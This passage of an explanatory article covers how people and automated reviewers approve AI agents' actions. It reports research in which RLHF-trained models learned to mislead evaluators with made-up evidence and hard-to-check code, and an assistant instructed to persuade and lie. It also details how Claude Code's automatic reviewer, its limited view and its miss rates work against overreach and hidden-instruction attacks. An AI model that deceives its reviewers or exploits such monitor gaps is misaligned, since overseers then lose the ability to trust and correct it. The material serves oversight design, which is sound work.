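A firm can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the manager refuses the update once the prompt lists the account numbers, the effect was hidden. If an accountant spots a problem in the same prompt, the manager lacked expertise. If the manager changes their mind after an hour with the contract, they needed more time. If none of this helps, the answer may not exist yet.

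A remedy for one cause may not help with another. An extra hour doesn't help someone who doesn't know the tax rule, and a tax expert can't know how a supplier will perform next winter. A better approval prompt can reveal a hidden effect, but the other three causes remain even if it shows everything.

### How training can make wrong answers more convincing

People who can't judge an answer may go by how convincing it looks. This affects AI models, because companies often train them on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the model can learn to make wrong answers look right.

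In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

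| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. After the training, people accepted more than half of the wrong reading answers, which is worse than chance.

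The evaluators worked at least as hard to check the trained models' output. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained models' wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics, and more consistent arguments, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

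These models were small and are now very old, and the programming result is based on only ten students. Too few human ratings were available to train the programming model, so the researchers rewarded it for passing two simple tests that imitated how the students checked programs. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The danger therefore seems to come from rewarding poor substitutes for correctness, including human approval.

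### When the assistant is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a later study with a newer model, examined whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps giving them wrong answers. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

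In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The assistant therefore had to talk the student out of a correct answer. It succeeded this often:

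| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student got feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust the assistant that had been wrong. Without it, they followed the assistant that had been wrong at least as often as the one that had been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one the student was unsure about, and students followed the assistant about 90% of the time, whatever its record.

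People trusted the assistant from the beginning and became warier only when feedback showed that it was wrong. Even without feedback, they could resist some false claims. Across the first two experiments, people's first conversation was about a question they had felt sure of, and the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

Reviewers at work often get feedback late or not at all. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear, that a business decision can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and that some questions never get a definite answer. The manager has a similar problem with the 12 chairs, because a supplier who is overpaid may not report it.

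Asking the agent for an explanation may not help. In the third experiment, the assistant won 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% when it only stated its answer. A reviewer who doesn't know the tax rule could question the agent for ten minutes and become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

The experiments don't show how often this happens at work. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, the students couldn't look anything up, and the questions were ones that people often get wrong. The study also didn't compare models before and after training, so it doesn't test whether RLHF still has the effect that Wen and colleagues found. But it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will realise on their own that an agent keeps making mistakes they can't see.

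### Proofs that software can check

Mathematicians have long had to rely on work they couldn't check themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can verify every result they need, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

Reviewers who cannot judge a proof themselves can rely on software if the proof is formal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. Lean is a programming language for writing these proofs.

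The need for such checks became clear in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. Human experts can't read papers nearly that fast.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the OpenAI papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

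Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is 3 or more. If someone enters this in Lean and forgets to exclude zero, Lean accepts the statement as well-formed even though 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false.

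That mistake would be discovered when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed "n = 3" instead of "n is 3 or more", Lean would accept a valid proof of a much weaker result.

Readers of the OpenAI papers could make a similar mistake by assuming that any Lean code that comes with a paper covers its main theorem. OpenAI never said that it always did, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

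Checking a statement is usually much quicker than checking its proof, but not always. One AI-generated proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

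Using software to prove that a program is correct works best when people can state exactly what they want. For example, software could prove that a payment program never pays the same invoice number twice. A manager would still have to notice that a supplier can bill one order under two numbers, which the proof doesn't rule out. An instruction like "choose a reliable supplier" can't be checked this way because it is too vague to prove.

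### Tests written before the work

A test is easier to produce than a proof. Someone writes down an input and the correct result, and software checks whether the agent's program produces that result. A person who can't read code can still know that an order for 10 chairs at $100 each should cost $1,000.

The reviewer should choose the test before the agent does the work, because someone who has already seen a plausible result may check only the parts that look doubtful. Before the agent starts, the office manager could calculate from the orders that the 40 payments should total no more than $18,400. A higher total would then reveal a problem without anyone having to find the faulty invoice.

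A few simple tests are not enough, however. The students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote their tests after receiving the program, and in an earlier pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The model had never seen the students' tests, but it had learned to pass simple tests like them. Keeping tests secret therefore doesn't help much if they are easy to predict.

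Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 2% of possible inputs. Three randomly chosen tests would miss the fault 94% of the time, and even 34, the average number in the study's full test sets, would miss it half the time. Unusual inputs are more likely to expose it, such as an order split across two deliveries, a refund or an invoice in another currency. The person approving the work should check which cases the tests cover as well as whether the program passed.

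Some companies use a measurement instead of a list of tests. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that work overnight to improve a score. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes. Another team uses agents to reduce a program's memory use. The measurement shows whether the agent is making progress, but an agent could save memory by removing a feature that somebody needs. Before the agent starts, a person has to decide what must stay the same.

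### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer decides

An automatic reviewer can judge actions that nobody has written a test for. The one in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, works in five stages:

1. When the agent opens a web page, file or other outside material, a program scans it for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder. Narrow permissions set by the user also count, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
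3. A language model takes a quick look at each remaining action and answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is "block", the model looks again and reasons about the action before it decides.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it stops the agent.

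The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve something, and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it was shown everything. It missed the least when it was shown only the actions, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

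The reviewer's limited view also has a drawback. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A person who saw only the same information couldn't either.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick look alone and for both looks together:

| | Quick look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
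| Real cases of overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents about 95% of the false refusals but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. That may be a sensible trade for programmers, who would otherwise switch the reviewer off, but a poor one for payments. At these rates, the quick look alone would wrongly stop about 34 actions in a 400-step invoice run, and both looks together would stop one or two. A firm that worries more about a wrong $400 transfer than about interruptions could send every action that fails the quick look to a person.

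The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warned that risky actions could get through if the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer knew too little about the user's systems. Clear limits in the original request therefore help an automatic reviewer as well as a human one.

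Anthropic reported in August that the reviewer now has more information. It can find out whether code is going to a public or a private place, because sending the same files may be routine in one case and a leak in the other. It can also see whether a command would discard unsaved work. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, are now off limits even if the user asks for them. To do one of these, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

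Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, but in a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

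In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. This result is weak evidence of how well the automatic reviewer works, because the company's latest models resisted nearly all such attacks on their own. With the permission checks off, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on average.

### Does this only move the trust to another model?

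People who can't tell whether an agent's action is right usually can't tell whether an automatic reviewer's verdict is right either. They have to trust a second model instead of the first, and the two may make the same mistakes. When auto mode came out, its reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as their agent. If the agent ran on that model too and misread "Pay the March invoices" as including invoices that arrived in March but were already paid, the reviewer could make the same mistake when it checked the payments. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer doesn't prevent this, because both read the same request.

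The usual reply is that a company can measure how often an automatic reviewer is wrong. It can run the reviewer on the same 10,000 actions after every update and compare the results, which would be slow and expensive with people. This is a good reply. In Anthropic's comparison, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%, which suggests that some people now trust their own approvals too much.

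Measuring how often a reviewer misses dangerous actions still requires human judgement, because someone first has to decide which actions were dangerous. Anthropic's 52 real cases were actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards. Human labelling works when the reviewer lacks time or expertise, because an expert can label the examples later without a deadline. But the collection can't include overreach that nobody noticed, so the reviewer's true miss rate may be higher than the measured one. Labelling is also impossible when nobody knows the right answer yet.

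Error rates also apply only to actions like those in the test. Anthropic's published miss rates for the full reviewer include 5.7%, 7%, 11% and 17%, depending on the set of actions. The tests were about programming, so the office manager can't use these rates to judge how often the reviewer would miss a wrong invoice. The reply is therefore convincing if a firm has measured the reviewer on its own kind of work, but much less so if it relies on the seller's figures.

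### Asking an independent expert

When the manager lacks the knowledge or the time, an expert can help, but the benefit has to justify the fee. Suppose a tax adviser charges $150 to check the foreign invoice, there is a 5% chance that the agent applied the wrong rule, and the adviser would catch 90% of such errors. If a mistake would cost $400, the expected benefit of the check is $18, less than the fee. If it could lead to a $20,000 tax bill, the expected benefit is $900. The check is worth more if the adviser's answer also settles the question for every later invoice from that country.

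Like any reviewer, the expert should study the original documents before seeing the agent's recommendation. The expert also needs to be free to say "I can't tell", which is hard when their boss wants the payment to go out that day.

More time can help even reviewers who lack special expertise. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Readers who had three minutes and were shown a persuasive wrong argument often got the same questions wrong. If the manager has ten minutes to read a 60-page contract, asking for a later deadline may be the easiest solution.

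The manager still has to find out what the expert checked. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the expert who wrote the Xena post to look at the 13 million lines of code. He or she tried to run the code in an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful, but the computer ran out of memory. The expert refused to make any claims about the work until Anthropic provided a much more powerful machine. Even then, a successful run would show only that Lean accepted the proof. Someone would still have to establish separately that the theorem in the code was Fermat's. A manager told only that an expert had looked at the proof wouldn't know which of these checks, if any, the expert had done.

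### Refusing or narrowing the task

Sometimes the best response is to refuse, or to approve something smaller that the reviewer can judge. The programmers in Vorwerck's customer stories use auto mode for most of their work but narrow what it may do:

- At Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. One engineer lets the agent write code without supervision but checks every comment it makes on a colleague's work before it goes out.
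- At the software company Gusto, an engineer goes back to checking each action by hand when the agent works on live systems.
- A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

These are success stories that a seller chose to publish, so they don't show how often such limits prevent harm. Returning to manual approval also makes sense only for someone who understands the actions. The engineer at Gusto can probably tell what a change to a live system will do, but a manager who can't would gain more from a rule that blocks the action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

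Narrowing is particularly useful when nobody can know the answer yet. The manager can't find out today whether the cheaper supplier will deliver on time in winter, and approving the switch would put every order at risk. They could instead let the agent place one $500 order and keep the old supplier for everything else. They would then lose at most about $500 on the order itself, and they would learn something about the new supplier.

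The manager still has to check that the purchasing software enforces the $500 limit. They also have to consider whether the trial resembles the real decision, because a small order in May is weak evidence about large ones in December. Someone also has to record when the goods arrive and compare the date with the agent's prediction. Without this feedback, the manager may trust the agent's next recommendation just as much even if this one was wrong.

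## Testing whether an approval step catches errors

The firm also needs feedback on the manager's approvals. It can't easily tell whether the manager stopped every wrong payment last year or none of them. One way to test the manager's checking is to mix deliberately wrong payments in with the real ones and count how many the manager stops.

### Why the approval rate can't measure quality

Most approval software already records how often people click "allow", but as with Claude Code's 97%, that number doesn't show how well they check. If 1% of actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and an absent one, whose computer clicks "allow" automatically, approves 100%. False refusals hide even this small difference:

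> approval rate = 1 − (share of bad actions × catch rate) − (share of good actions × false refusal rate)

A reviewer who approves 97% of actions may have caught every bad one and wrongly refused 2% of the good ones, or may have caught no bad ones and wrongly refused 3% of the good ones.

Counting refusals doesn't show how well an approval step catches errors. Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer blocked something in about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work", but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through.

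### Running the test

A test of the invoice approvals could go like this:

1. **Define a bad action.** For example, a payment is bad if it exceeds the order, covers goods that never arrived, repeats an earlier payment or goes to an account outside the supplier file. Two people should apply the definition separately to some old payments. If they often disagree, the definition needs work.
2. **Prepare the errors.** The firm's own past mistakes are the best source, with the names and amounts changed. Someone other than the manager should prepare them, and note whether the evidence is on the prompt, in a linked document or somewhere the manager can't look.
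3. **Place them at random.** If the seeded errors always come at the end of a batch, the manager will learn to expect them there.
4. **Record every decision.** The software should store what the manager decided, how long it took, how many prompts came before it, and whether the manager opened the invoice.
5. **Give the same payments to an automatic reviewer.** It should get the same documents as the manager.
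6. **Audit some real approvals.** A colleague rechecks a random sample of the payments that the manager approved. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

Choosing how many errors to seed is hard. If 1% of real actions are bad and the firm seeds errors at the same rate, a reviewer has to make about 2,000 decisions to see 20 seeded errors. A higher rate gives faster results, but people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

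Anthropic's study avoided this problem by showing each of 1,053 testers a single dangerous command. A firm with 50 reviewers could do something similar, but a firm with one office manager has to collect results over time, and two seeded invoices a month provide only 24 results a year.

### Keeping the fake payments harmless

If a firm changes only the text of a real prompt, as Anthropic did, the action behind it must go back into the queue because nobody has reviewed it. Software that compares a hash of the approved action with a hash of the action about to run would also detect the mismatch, so the test should have its own route through the software, and the hash check should stay on for real payments.

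The other option is to create a complete fake invoice, with a matching order and delivery record. This looks more realistic, but the fake documents could end up in the accounts. The payment program should keep a list of the seeded invoices and remove them before it sends anything to the bank. The fake invoice should also carry an account number that can't receive money, in case the program fails. Somebody should test the whole arrangement with a one-cent invoice first.

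Immediate feedback matters here too, because a manager who spots a fake fraud may otherwise phone the bank or freeze a real supplier's account.

The manager should know that some payments are fake, roughly how many, what the software records and who will see the results. An employee who discovers secret tests may start to assume every odd invoice is a test. Anthropic told its testers less, which is reasonable for a single study with paid testers.

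Knowing about the tests will probably make the manager more careful, so the result applies to a reviewer who expects to be tested. If the firm stops testing, it can't assume the catch rate will stay the same.

### How much 20 seeded errors can tell

Suppose that over ten months the manager catches 3 of 20 seeded errors, or 15%. The true catch rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small number. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

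> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the formula gives (0.246 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give −1% to 31%, but a catch rate can't be negative.

Anthropic's testers caught a similar share, 143 of 1,053, but the interval is only about 12% to 16% because there were so many of them. The next table shows how the interval narrows if the manager catches 60% of the seeded errors:

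| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Twenty seeded errors can still reveal a serious problem. If the firm believed the manager caught 60% of errors, a result of 3 out of 20 is strong evidence that the firm was wrong. But 20 errors are too few to compare people. A colleague who catches 6 of 20 has an interval of 15% to 52%, which overlaps heavily with the manager's, so it would be unfair to reward one and warn the other.

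The firm can measure false refusals more precisely, because the manager sees far more correct payments. If the manager wrongly refuses 2 of the 380 correct payments in those ten months, the rate is 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 1.9%.

These intervals account only for chance. If all 20 seeded errors were wrong quantities, the result tells the firm nothing about fake account numbers.

### Comparing the manager with the alternatives

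A catch rate of 15% sounds terrible, but it may still be better than no review. Suppose an automatic reviewer catches 14 of the same 20 errors and wrongly blocks 4% of good payments, and that each false refusal costs the firm $20. These are the costs for an ordinary batch of 40 invoices with two wrong ones:

| | No review | Manager | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0% | 15% | 70% |
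| Expected loss from wrong payments | $800 | $680 | $240 |
| Manager's time | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| False refusals | $0 | $4 | $30 |
| Total | $800 | $724 | $270 |

The manager's review seems to save $76 per batch. But at the low end of the interval, it would prevent only $42 of losses and cost $44, so the firm can't be sure it is worth doing. The automatic reviewer is clearly better here, although the table doesn't include the price of the software.

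Before removing the manager's review, the firm should check whether the manager caught any of the six errors that the automatic reviewer missed. If the manager caught two, keeping both reviewers might be worthwhile. If the manager caught none, that wouldn't show the manager's review is useless, because a person who catches 39% of such errors could plausibly miss six in a row.

### Signs that a review is a formality

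A firm without seeded errors can still look for warning signs in its records:

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions faster than anyone could read the text | The reviewer didn't read all of it before that click | That the decision was wrong, or that slower reviewers read the text |
| No refusals | The reviewer probably missed something, if there were many actions and errors are known to occur | Anything much, if there were few actions |
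| Catches fall as the session goes on | The later checks are less effective | Whether the cause is fatigue, harder cases or different reviewers |

Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 60-word approval prompt takes around 15 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it in two seconds has had time to read about eight words. That may be enough if the software marks a mismatch in red, but not if the evidence is in a linked invoice that the reviewer never opened.

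Whether a lack of refusals is suspicious depends on the error rate and the number of actions reviewed. If 1% of actions are bad, there is a 37% chance that 100 actions include no bad ones, so a careful reviewer might have had nothing to refuse. For 500 actions, the chance is below 1%.

A decline during the session takes more data to confirm. A firm would need roughly 105 seeded errors early in its sessions and another 105 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Anthropic's study, from 17% to 5%.

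### The doctors who signed in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to review bills. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed it off. A false approval here is a doctor's signature on a denial that should not have gone out.

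According to internal records that ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total across all the doctors. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once. Other former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records.

Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it couldn't use the number of successful appeals to measure how many denials were wrong. One patient who did appeal, himself a doctor, had received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. He lost the appeal and asked for an outside review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary.

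Cigna (2023) replied in a press release that PxDx was simple matching software, without AI or an algorithm, used for about 50 low-cost procedures. It said that patients had already received the treatment and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. On a separate page about the process, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94% of claims that went through PxDx and that doctors reviewed those whose codes didn't match.

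If Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, they can't have studied patients' files. The denials could still have been right, since the software may have applied Cigna's policy correctly. The important number is how often a doctor refused to sign a denial, and neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives it.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, pointing out that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), reasoning that an algorithm that decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button" does not fit the plain language of the plan.

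The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish what the doctors did. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills.

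Cigna and the patients still disagree about the facts. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed. The patients call this "superficial rubber-stamping". By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class and January 2027 for Cigna to respond.

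Seeded errors could have tested Cigna's account while the system was in use, but someone would first have had to decide what counted as a wrong denial. If the doctors only had to confirm that the codes didn't match, the test could include denials where the codes did match. If they had to judge whether the patient needed the treatment, the test should include claims where only the patient's file showed the need. Doctors who never opened the file would have missed nearly all of those errors, however attentive they were.

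### What European law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. An agent that only pays a firm's suppliers probably falls outside this category. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

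For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Our office manager would see only 12 seeded invoices in that time, so a firm that wants useful statistics should keep its test results for longer.

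These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates | | 2 August 2028 |

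The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit this and other requirements for some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could try to meet the rule on automation bias with a warning or a training video, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the seller of a hiring system can't stop an employer from giving one person 1,000 applications a day to review.

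Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

An organisation can't avoid this rule by having a person sign everything. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities explain that human involvement must be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

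Suppose an agent recommends rejecting 300 job applicants and a manager confirms all the rejections in six minutes. The manager spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each applicant, so the employer would have great difficulty showing that the manager considered the relevant data. The GDPR's rules may still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the EU institutions were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR.

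### What a test could show a regulator

Seeded errors could give the employer much better evidence than a written policy that a person reviews every rejection. Suppose the employer seeds 100 recommendations to reject clearly qualified applicants, and its reviewers overturn 80. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such errors they overturn is about 71% to 87%. This would show that the reviewers can recognise such mistakes and do overrule the agent. If they overturned none, a regulator would have good reason to treat the decisions as fully automated.

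The employer should also show how it chose the errors, how often it planted them, how many good recommendations the reviewers wrongly overturned, and what it changed afterwards. Otherwise, it could get an impressive result by planting only obvious mistakes.

Even a good result doesn't prove that the review is lawful. Reviewers may overturn seeded errors freely but hesitate over real ones, for example if their boss complains whenever they slow down hiring. A regulator would have to ask about such pressure separately.

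If a firm learns from a test that its reviewers catch 15% of errors and changes nothing, the test becomes evidence that it knew about the problem. Some firms may prefer not to test because of this risk, so regulators would do well to ask for such tests.

### Who answers for an approval nobody could check

The laws above put most of the responsibility on organisations. The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide and use the system, and the GDPR imposes them mainly on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Similarly, the patients in the Cigna case sued the company rather than the doctors who signed.

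An approval step doesn't always protect the individual reviewer. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who only rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state requirements. A signature can also become evidence against the signer, as with the signed payment records in AP2. A reviewer who can't check an action should therefore refuse it or state in writing what they couldn't check.

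Test results can help an organisation decide who should fix a problem. If every reviewer misses the same seeded error because the prompt doesn't show the account number, the designer should change the prompt. If reviewers catch the error in the morning but miss it after 200 approvals, whoever sets the workload should reduce it. If most reviewers catch it and one person repeatedly doesn't, that person may need training or a different job, provided there are enough seeded errors to rule out bad luck.
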